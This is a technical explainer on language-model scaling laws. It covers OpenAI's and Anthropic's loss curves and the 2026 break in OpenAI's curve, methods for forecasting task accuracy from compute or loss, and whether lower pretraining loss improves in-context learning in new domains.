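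The ratio is much less certain than the existence of a break because the earlier slope is close to zero and depends heavily on GPT-3.5. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the loss fell by 0.025 in 33 months, or about 0.009 a year. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it fell by 0.127 in 11 months, or 0.139 a year, 15 times as fast.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the first author of the 2020 study of scaling laws. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before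 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies measured loss on different text, so the levels are not comparable.

Both companies plotted loss against time instead of compute, so neither series can confirm or refute a scaling law. GPT-4.5, for example, had a lower loss than any model OpenAI released in the following 11 months, including GPT-4.1, which came out two months later. Mowshowitz attributes this to GPT-4.5's larger size. If that is right, the loss rose after GPT-4.5 because OpenAI went back to smaller models, and the rise is not evidence against scaling.

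### Could the break be a measurement error?

OpenAI may not have corrected its losses for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokens were 5 percent longer on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.861 per old token. Without the correction, the progress made in 2024 would look smaller than it was, and the later break would look sharper.

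The change of tokenizer could not have caused the 2026 fall in loss, which came two years later. A second, unannounced change would probably show up as a single step. The largest step in 2026 is the drop of 0.045 from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Excluding that drop, the loss still fell by 0.082 in 11 months, about four times the earlier rate in METR's fit.

The test set is also small, which OpenAI acknowledges, according to Mowshowitz. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats, the standard error of the average over 100,000 independent tokens would be about 0.006. A comparison between two models should be more precise than that, because both have higher losses on the same passages. Noise of about 0.006 could reverse the order of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which are 0.005 apart, but it could hardly produce a fall of 0.127 over five releases.

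Bias is a more serious worry than noise. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. He points out that recent models train more heavily on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov tested this on 19 open models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using code, web text and miscellaneous text newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, and the choice of mixture barely changed the estimated link between loss and capability. This makes Ord's explanation less likely. However, losses on individual datasets within the mixtures were not always so strongly correlated, and OpenAI's series comes from one codebase.

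### Catch-up, better methods or a faster pace

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The break coincides with a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so the five or six months that gw estimates between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave room for several overlapping increases in scale. gw does not claim that this is certainly true, but treats it as the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

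The losses allow a rough test of this idea. The table shows how much more compute an unchanged recipe would have needed to produce each fall in loss, using the compute exponent of 0.178 from the refitted Chinchilla formula and several possible values for the unknown loss floor.

| Assumed floor | GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, 33 months | GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
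| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 3.9 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 9.3 times |
| 0.6 | 1.6 times | 26 times |
| 0.7 | 2.0 times | about 560 times |

Kim and colleagues estimate that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, or 45-fold over 33 months and 3.6-fold over 11. In every row, the models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 improved far less than a 45-fold increase in compute should have allowed. Even with an exponent of 0.05, the largest figure in that column would be about 12. Something therefore held OpenAI's released base models back, whether failed runs or a preference for models that were cheap to run. This supports gw's account of the slow years.

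The figures for 2026 are harder to interpret. If the floor is at 0.3 or below, ordinary growth in compute explains nearly all of the fall. If it is at 0.6, OpenAI must have caught up after falling behind, greatly improved its methods, or both. The exponent is taken from web text and may also be wrong for OpenAI's code. A smaller exponent would raise all these figures.

Better methods could account for a substantial part of the fall. If the exponent stays the same, a 1.4-times gain like ADANA's would lower the reducible loss by about 6 percent. If the floor is 0.5, that is 0.023 nats for a model like GPT-5.2, or almost a fifth of the fall in 2026. A few independent gains of this size, introduced together after years of research, would look like a sudden break on a chart of release dates. Catch-up and better methods are compatible explanations, and gw's account includes both.

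A lasting acceleration would mean that each year of work lowers the loss faster than before, perhaps because AI systems help with the research. The available testimony suggests that AI help was not the main cause of the speed-up. 日本時事新聞 reports that Pachocki credits most of it to long-term investment in research and compute, and only part to automation. OpenAI's pretraining staff said that all the ideas they considered important for GPT-6 Astra came from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and some said that it had contributed a key insight. If that contribution grows, a fall in loss that began as catch-up could become a lasting acceleration.

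General capability scores do not resolve the question either. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a matching break in 2026. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. Progress on that skill could raise test scores while barely changing the base model's loss, so the scores may have risen steadily during the years when OpenAI's loss was flat.

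If catch-up explains the fall, the fall should slow as the backlog of research and unused compute runs out, whereas a lasting acceleration would let it continue. The internal model's 0.732 shows no slowing yet, but it is a single point with no release date to compare with the others.

### The compute data that would settle it

OpenAI would have to publish each base model's training compute, and a loss that does not depend on the tokenizer, such as loss per byte, before anyone could test a scaling law with these models. Parameter and training token counts would also help, because a model trained for longer than is compute-optimal has a higher loss than the best curve predicts for its compute, even when nothing has gone wrong.

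Extra compute would explain the 2026 models' lower loss if they lay further along the curve fitted to the earlier models. If they lay below that curve, OpenAI must have improved its methods or data. To measure the improvement, it could train small models with the old and new recipes and compare how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same loss. It would have to repeat the comparison at several compute budgets, since Ferbach and colleagues' results show that an advantage can shrink or grow with scale.

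OpenAI could release much of this without revealing its actual compute budgets, because multiplying every compute figure by the same factor only moves the curve sideways. Relative figures, like those in the GPT-4 chart, would be enough to show whether the newer models follow the old curve. If OpenAI also published each forecast before the run finished, outsiders could check the curve against results that weren't used to fit it.

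## Translate loss into task performance

Most developers want to know how well a model will perform on tasks, such as how many exam questions it will answer correctly or how many of its programs will run. Even an accurate forecast of pretraining loss does not measure this. To forecast task scores, researchers usually use compute to predict the model's loss on the test's correct answers, then convert this task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

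### A forecast in two steps

Most of the tests are multiple choice. The model gets a question right if it gives the text of the correct option a higher probability than the text of any other option. Task loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability of the correct option's text. It leaves out the boilerplate and punctuation that contribute to pretraining loss, so it should follow the test score more closely.

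Suppose small runs give this law for the task loss, where C is training compute in operations:

task loss = 0.40 + 1.60·(C/10¹⁸)^(−0.15)

Suppose also that accuracy on questions with four options follows

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.70/(1 + e^(10·(task loss − 1)))

All these numbers are invented. A model that guesses at random gets a quarter of the questions right, and the ceiling is 95 percent because some answer keys are wrong. The curve is steepest at a task loss of 1. The last column of the table uses a gentler curve, which has 6 in place of the 10 and is steepest at 0.865.

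| Compute | Task loss | Accuracy | Accuracy, gentler curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.00 | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.53 | 25.3% | 26.3% |
| 10²⁰ | 1.20 | 33.2% | 33.2% |
| 10²¹ | 0.97 | 65.6% | 49.6% |
| 10²² | 0.80 | 86.5% | 66.6% |
| 10²³ | 0.68 | 92.1% | 77.3% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.60 | 93.7% | 83.1% |

On the steeper curve, a fall in task loss from 1.05 to 0.95 adds 17 points of accuracy. The same fall adds only half a point if it starts at 1.55, and about one point if it starts at 0.65. In the middle of the curve, where accuracy changes fastest, an error of 0.02 in the predicted task loss becomes an error of 3.5 points in accuracy.

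A developer who had trained models only up to 10²⁰ operations could hardly tell the two curves apart. In that range they differ by at most about 1.6 points, which is close to the 1.4 points or so that chance typically moves a score near 25 percent on a test of 1,000 questions. At 10²² operations, the curves are 20 points apart. Small runs can therefore be enough to fit the loss law but leave the S-curve almost undetermined.

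Meta faced this problem when it forecast Llama 3's scores, so it added its older, larger Llama 2 models to the data for the S-curve. These models supply points further up the curve, but including them assumes that the relationship between task loss and accuracy is the same for old and new models.

In 2024, Bhagia and colleagues tested the two-step method with a "ladder" of small models, which took about 1 percent of the compute of the two models they wanted to predict. Those were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. On four of eight tasks, the forecasts came within 2 points of both models' accuracy. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points, nearly as large as the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla on MMLU.

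The tasks with large errors also tended to have scores that fluctuated between neighbouring checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. If a score moves by several points near the end of a run, no curve can predict the final value exactly. Part of the 6.9 points is probably this noise.

### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors build up over the two steps. Their team at Apple trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and fitted accuracy on twelve tests straight to compute:

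−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. On a test with four options per question, a raw score of 40 percent becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.20. A and α are constants fitted to each test. If α were 0.2, a model with a Q of 5 percent would reach 15 percent with ten times the compute, 30 percent with a hundred times and 47 percent with a thousand times.

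The team fitted the law to runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more flexible curve with a bend had an average error of 2.5 points but was more accurate on six of the twelve tests, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer one curve to the other.

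These fits all used models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. For other ratios, the team replaced A/C^α with separate terms for model size and training tokens, as in the Chinchilla formula but without its constant floor. The average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included the most over-trained models, at 160 tokens per parameter. Leaving out the floor assumes that enough compute would produce a perfect score, which is not possible on a test with wrong answer keys. The paper also gives a version whose maximum score is below perfect.

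Apple's 2.0 points and the ladder's 6.9 are not directly comparable, because the ladder forecasts reached models with more than 30 times the compute of any small run, a much harder test than Apple's factor of 6.7. Krajewski and colleagues made a fairer comparison on their own runs, where the direct law extrapolated better than the two-step method. The direct law also suits tests in which the model writes a program or works out a sum, because these have no list of options and no obvious task loss.

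OpenAI had already made a longer-range forecast of this kind, predicting GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The formula was nearly the same as Apple's, but it averaged the logarithms of the success rates on individual problems. The success rates on some problems did not improve steadily with scale, even though the average did.

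### Are sudden gains real?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did much better, which seems to conflict with a smooth law for accuracy. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the small models' results could not have predicted it. In the GPT-3 family, for example, accuracy on three-digit addition stayed near zero until the models reached about 13 billion parameters.

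Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose the model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with the same probability, independently of the others. The table compares two ways of scoring that answer.

| Probability of each token | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
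| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by two at each row, while the share of fully correct answers barely changes at first and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, the GPT-3 models improved gradually. Using larger sets of questions, they also found that small models scored slightly above zero where earlier tests had shown scores of zero. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade.

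Wei and colleagues also noticed that loss on some tasks fell while accuracy stayed at chance, so both sides agree on much of the evidence. The same arithmetic explains why Apple's law can work. The chance of getting ten tokens right is the single-token probability to the power of 10, so its negative logarithm is ten times the loss per token. If that loss falls as a power of compute, so does the negative logarithm of accuracy, even though accuracy can seem to jump suddenly on an ordinary chart.

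Some sudden gains may still be real. A program with one wrong token may not run, so exact match is the right metric for many purposes, and developers need to know when exact-match scores will rise. In 2024, Du and colleagues found that on some tests, models performed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and that the threshold remained under smoother metrics.

Multiple-choice tests add a further difficulty, which Schaeffer and colleagues examined in 2024, because accuracy depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and the best wrong answer 0.05, while a larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. The larger model's loss on the right answer is 0.69 nats lower, but it gets the question wrong where the small model got it right.

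To forecast accuracy on such a test, researchers would have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues measured these probabilities question by question in several model families and found that they fluctuate as compute grows. Pretraining loss avoids this problem because it depends only on the probability of the token that came next. This is a good explanation of why loss is much easier to forecast than a test score. It also applies to the task loss used in two-step forecasts, which ignores the wrong options too.

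### How many tasks follow a smooth curve

In 2025, Lourie and colleagues examined the results that Gadre and colleagues had published for their over-trained models and found that only 18 of 46 tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, showed no trend, scattered widely or jumped, so a developer could not solve the problem by dropping a few tests. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which training corpus seemed better for a task.

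Gadre and colleagues had reported a smooth relation between loss and average error on 17 of the 46 tasks, chosen because even a small model could do clearly better than chance on them. Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual tasks, and the selection removes tasks that the models could barely attempt. Both steps are sensible for comparing models, but they are of little help in forecasting performance on one particular task.

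Krajewski and colleagues cite Lourie and colleagues among those who consider forecasts of task performance unreliable, and present their own results as evidence against this view. But their twelve tests are popular ones, and they fitted the law for extrapolation only to runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance. Lourie and colleagues included many tasks on which small models had hardly begun to improve. On a 300-question test, the standard error for a score near 25 percent is 2.5 points, so a true gain of 3 points could easily look like no trend.

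The two findings are therefore compatible. If the training recipe stays the same, accuracy on common tests seems fairly predictable once the small models have clearly risen above chance. Before that point there may be no trend to fit. The figure of 39 percent describes one set of models and tasks, and would probably be higher for larger models on the same tasks. It is still a good reason to test each task separately instead of assuming it will behave like the average.

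### Equal loss, unequal ability

All of these forecasts concern base models. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding successful answers, can change its abilities a great deal. OpenAI's figures include several models with nearly the same pretraining loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports these models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

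| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses differ by only 0.002. According to Ivanov, Epoch AI puts the usual progress of the best models at 16.6 points a year, so the difference is worth more than a year, assuming that the two versions of the index have similar scales. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, with scores of 130, 133 and 140.

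Pretraining loss cannot reflect these gains because developers measure it on the base model, before reinforcement learning. o1 and o3 also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that such reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. A model can therefore become much better at mathematics while its pretraining loss, which scaling laws predict, stays the same.

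GPT-4.5 shows the opposite mismatch, since it had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan infers from this that a limit on loss alone would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Faisal quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. Ivanov gives an extreme example of why a high loss proves little. A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

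Loss still helps predict task performance. For 19 open reasoning models, Ivanov predicted the Epoch score from the base model's loss and the release date, which together explained 90 percent of the variation. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. From GPT-4o to o3, it rose more than three times as fast, by 22 points in 11 months. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so the yearly rate excludes the one-time gain from adding reasoning.

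According to overfeed.news, Pachocki notes that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at a loss of about 0.76, and expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. This informal forecast includes no probability or specific task, so it will be hard to check later. It also assumes that post-training will continue to turn lower loss into new abilities.

Some forecasters don't use pretraining loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting how well models perform as agents. Some predict the score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a model's general performance across tests or its Elo rating, which is based on people's choices between two models' answers, and then use that to predict the score. Unlike pretraining loss, both intermediate measures reflect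 the effects of post-training.

### METR's hypothesis about the two trends

In a research note of 5 December 2026, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed a hypothesis for why neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll reports that METR reviews such notes less than its full reports and that they do not necessarily represent the whole organisation's view.

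The idea is that a score depends both on how well a model predicts the next token and on how effectively it uses long outputs, for instance to try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Both indices let models write at length, so they measure the combined effect of these two abilities. If so, OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of long outputs at some times and mainly in prediction at others.

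Suppose hypothetically that, until 2025, longer reasoning added 13 points a year to the index and better base models added 2. If longer reasoning added 4 points in 2026 and better base models added 11, the index would still rise by 15 points that year, but the loss curve would bend sharply.

Evidence from the earlier period fits this hypothesis. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. The hypothesis is weaker for 2026, when gains from long outputs would have had to slow just as the base models began to improve faster. It does not by itself explain why the gains would slow then.

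The indices may also be too imprecise to show a modest acceleration. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, about 7 points. At 16.6 points a year, the best models gain about 14 points in ten months. If that rate had doubled, the extra 14 points would be easy to see, but a 25% increase would add only 3.5 points.

A direct test would limit every model to very short answers. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should have risen slowly from 2023 to 2025 and quickly in 2026. Scores with unlimited output should show no such change.

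### When to distrust a task forecast

Even without post-training, changing the training text can make a forecast inaccurate. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung et al., 2026) compares models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens from different corpora. On each of ten tests, models scored higher when the word frequencies in their training corpus were closer to those in the test. Models trained on C4, an older web corpus, did better than those trained on two newer and supposedly better corpora on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense, but worse on most of the other tests.

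The team then filtered one corpus to bring its word frequencies closer to those of seven chosen tests. Accuracy on these tests rose by about 14 points for each bit by which the mismatch fell, but accuracy on four other tests did not improve consistently. A developer who switches to a corpus that is more like the test can therefore score higher than forecast without building a generally better model, and switching to one that is less like the test can make a sound forecast look wrong.

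Several other signs should make a reader doubt a task forecast:

- Most of the small models score within a few points of chance, so the data contain little information about where the S-curve rises.
- The score moves by several points between the last few checkpoints of a single run. A forecast with a narrower error range than that is too confident.
- The forecaster fitted the S-curve to models from another family, or to models trained on other text, and did not check it on the new recipe.
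- The evidence is an average over many tests, but the decision depends on one of them.
- The small runs answered by ranking options, while the finished model will write its own answers.
- The developer plans to add reinforcement learning or longer reasoning after pretraining. A forecast from base models then covers only the starting point, and a model like o3 can finish far above it.

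## Judge whether lower loss makes a better prior

A developer who wants to reuse a model in an unfamiliar domain needs to know how quickly it will learn there. The usual argument that scaling helps has five premises:

1. More training compute lowers pretraining loss predictably.
2. Lower loss brings the model's probabilities closer to those of the source that produced its training text.
3. Text contains many different tasks, so a model close to its source can work out from a few examples which task it faces.
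4. The improvement reaches rare material and text unlike the training text.
5. Unfamiliar domains resemble the tasks in text closely enough for this ability to carry over.

If all five premises hold, larger pretrained models should need less data to learn unfamiliar domains. The first is well supported, so the argument depends on the other four.

### Loss as code length

A model's loss in bits is also the average length of the code that a compression program can build from its probabilities using arithmetic coding. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each token, narrows it by a fraction equal to the probability the model gave that token. Two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 leave an interval 1/8 wide, and identifying a point in it takes about three bits, the sum of the two negative base-2 logarithms (1 + 2).

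The table shows the average code length per toss for three models of the bent coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time.

| Model's probability of heads | Bits per toss | Excess over the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.531 |
| 70% | 0.637 | 0.168 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0 |

Even the perfect model needs 0.469 bits, because the coin is partly random. This minimum is the source's entropy. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source's probabilities p and the model's probabilities q:

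excess = Σ p(x)·log₂(p(x)/q(x))

For the 70 percent model, this gives 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) = 0.168. The excess is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities match the source exactly. For text, x is the next token and the excess is averaged over contexts. Since the source's entropy is fixed, any fall in the loss is a fall in the divergence, so the second premise is true by definition.

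But the source is the mix of training texts, and each kind of text counts in proportion to its share. Suppose one token in 10,000 comes from a rare field, and the model's loss on those tokens is 2 nats higher than it could be. This adds only 0.0002 nats to the average loss, a hundredth of the difference between repeats of the same run. The model could learn or forget the whole field without visibly changing the loss curve.

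A low average loss limits the error on common material. If the context makes clear what kind of text the model is reading, the excess loss on each kind is at most the overall excess divided by that kind's share of the text. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the overall excess, or reducible loss, is 0.157 nats per token at Gopher's budget. If the fitted floor is right, the excess on material that makes up half the text is at most 0.31 nats per token. For the rare field, which makes up one token in 10,000, the limit is 1,570 nats per token, too high to be informative.

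### Learning from a prompt as inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain how next-token prediction could produce a learner. They suppose that a hidden concept governs each training document, such as the usual pattern of a short biography. To predict the later sentences well, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones. It can then do the same with a prompt containing examples of a task:

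p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

The model makes a prediction under each concept, weights it by that concept's probability given the prompt, and sums the results.

One of their prompts states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. Suppose there are only two concepts. In the first, a nationality follows the name, and the model gives the correct nationality a probability of 0.5. In the second, an occupation usually follows, and the model gives the correct nationality a probability of 0.05. The occupation concept is nine times as common in the training text, so the nationality concept starts with a weight of 0.1.

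Before any examples, the probability of "Polish" is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095. The Einstein example is ten times as likely under the nationality pattern, so its odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9. The nationality pattern now has a weight of 0.526, and the probability of "Polish" rises to 0.287. The first results column in the table continues this calculation, and the other two start with much less weight on the nationality pattern.

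| Examples | Initial weight 1 in 10 | Initial weight 1 in a million | Initial weight zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 28.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 46.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 49.6% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 50.0% | 49.6% | 5.0% |

A learner that gives the true task a weight of zero never learns it. With any positive weight w, the learner's probability for the whole series of answers is at least w times the probability under the true task. Its total code length is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits longer than that of a learner that knew the task from the start. This limit is 3.3 bits for a weight of 1 in 10 and 20 bits for 1 in a million. A better prior for a domain gives more weight to the tasks found there, and each doubling of the weight shortens the total code by at most one bit.

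*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) concludes that uncertainty about the task limits performance on a new prompt, no matter how good the pretraining was.

Xie and colleagues prove that the model's predictions become optimal with enough examples, assuming that the prior covers the true concept and that the examples provide enough evidence to outweigh the oddness of the prompt. For example, biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". If that jump were 20 times less likely under the nationality pattern than under the occupation pattern, each further example would halve the odds of the right answer instead of multiplying them by ten. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

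The team also trained small networks on artificial text generated from a mixture of concepts. Both transformers and an older type of network learned from examples in the prompt, but this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training text. Larger models made better use of the examples even when their pretraining loss was the same.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, repeated the experiment with equal training compute for every model. A two-layer model reached a loss of 1.348 on held-out text and a three-layer model 1.341, a difference of 0.007 nats, yet only models with at least three layers learned from examples in context. This is a serious problem for any inference from loss alone, although learning in context may simply require a third layer, which every large model has.

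Arora and colleagues turned the calculation behind the table into a formula for how predictions improve with more examples. When they fitted it to the first 5 percent of each learning curve and predicted the rest, the formula's typical error was 4.9 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for a power law. The fitted prior weights were roughly equal, matching the artificial text, which used its five concepts equally often. On the full curves, a power law fitted about as well, so a good fit is only weak evidence of Bayesian inference.

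### Other kinds of text

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether improvement carries over to text unlike the training text. They found that loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text fell in parallel with the training loss and depended almost entirely on it. A large model partway through training did about as well on the other text as a smaller, fully trained model with the same loss on WebText2, the training dataset.

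"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" in one place describes the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on other text as growing very slowly. Even a constant gap becomes a larger fraction of the loss as the loss falls. With a gap of 0.4 nats, the loss on other text is 10 percent higher than the training loss for a model with a training loss of 4.0, and 17 percent higher for a model with a training loss of 2.4.

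Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, used a wider range of text. They trained 528 models on six corpora, including ordinary web pages, mathematical text and pure code, and tested each model on the other corpora. One formula described most of the results well:

loss on other text = K·(training loss − E)^κ + F

E is the floor of the training loss, and F is the loss that an ideal model of the training corpus would have on the other text. K and κ are fitted constants. For most pairs of corpora, κ was close to 1, so the two losses fell together almost in a straight line. But when the training corpus was web text with little code and the other text was pure code, κ was clearly above 1, so further cuts in training loss brought diminishing returns on code. For example, if K is 1, κ is 2 and F is 2.0, cutting the reducible training loss from 1.0 to 0.5 lowers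 the loss on code from 3.0 to 2.25, but cutting it again to 0.25 lowers the loss on code only to 2.06.

F was also often well above the lowest loss reachable by training directly on the other corpus, even when the two corpora were similar collections of web text. More compute on the same corpus cannot close this gap. The estimates of F are extrapolations, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect errors in the floors cause many of their poor fits. Still, the curves predicted the losses of models trained with 20 times as much compute.

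A similar formula relates the losses of same-size models trained on different corpora for the same number of tokens. A developer who has fitted a scaling law on one corpus can use this formula to transfer the law to another with only eight new runs. For a corpus of code, the transferred law explained 98.6 percent of the variation in loss, compared with 45 percent for a law fitted to the eight runs alone.

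None of these models was fine-tuned on the new corpus, so the results do not measure effective data transferred, which is the extra domain data that a model trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained one. A model with a high loss on code might still adapt faster during fine-tuning than one with a low loss.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared loss with task scores across 31 public base models from different developers. It measured loss in bits per character, because the models' tokenizers differ, and used recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen. Average scores on 12 benchmarks rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line.

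How well code length predicted mathematics test scores depended heavily on the text used to measure it. The correlation was −0.95 for mathematics papers but only −0.62 for general web pages. Code length on the papers accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in scores, compared with about 39 percent for the web pages. Mathematics is common on the web, so code length on web pages is likely to be an even worse guide to performance in a domain that hardly appears there.

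The correlation also does not show that lower loss caused the higher scores, because larger training budgets usually improve both. Huang and colleagues warn that the correlation may not hold for models that have not yet acquired the abilities tested. According to *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026), many standard benchmarks are only weakly outside the training distribution, so good scores on them are limited evidence about unfamiliar domains.

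### Larger models and examples in the prompt

The best-known early evidence that scale improves learning itself came from GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, using prompts with only an instruction (zero-shot) and prompts that usually also included 10 to 100 examples (few-shot). Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, examples raised the largest model's accuracy from 64.3 to 71.2 percent. The examples helped less on some reading comprehension tests and on ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

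Kaplan and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the loss itself. Later tokens in a passage are easier to predict because the model has more text to go on, and loss fell faster over the course of a passage for larger models.

GPT-3's widening gap may partly reflect the S-shaped relation between task loss and accuracy, since the small models were often near chance. Brown and colleagues also left open whether the model was learning new tasks or recognizing tasks from its training text. In the two-concept example, the model only recognizes the task, because it learned in training that Curie was Polish and the examples just indicate which fact to supply.

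Later studies do not show that larger models generally gain more from examples. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) tested five models on sorting 200 news articles into four topics. The scores below are F1, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

| Model | No examples | 1 example | 2 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
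| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The smaller model gained far more from one example, and the larger one did best with none. This is one easy task, on which the larger model had little room to improve. The larger model's drop and partial recovery may have the same cause as in Xie and colleagues' artificial experiments, where a prompt with no examples sometimes beat one with a few. Dwivedi and Soni did not test this explanation.

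On mathematics problems, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples gave recent strong models little or no advantage over a plain instruction. This fits the Bayesian account, since examples add little when a model can already identify the task. Because the benefit of examples can shrink when the prior improves, it is a poor measure of the prior's quality.

A harder test is to give the model hundreds of examples, and the results conflict. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), performance rose and then fell, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples. But in *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept improving as long as all the added examples had correct labels. Different models and tasks may explain the disagreement.

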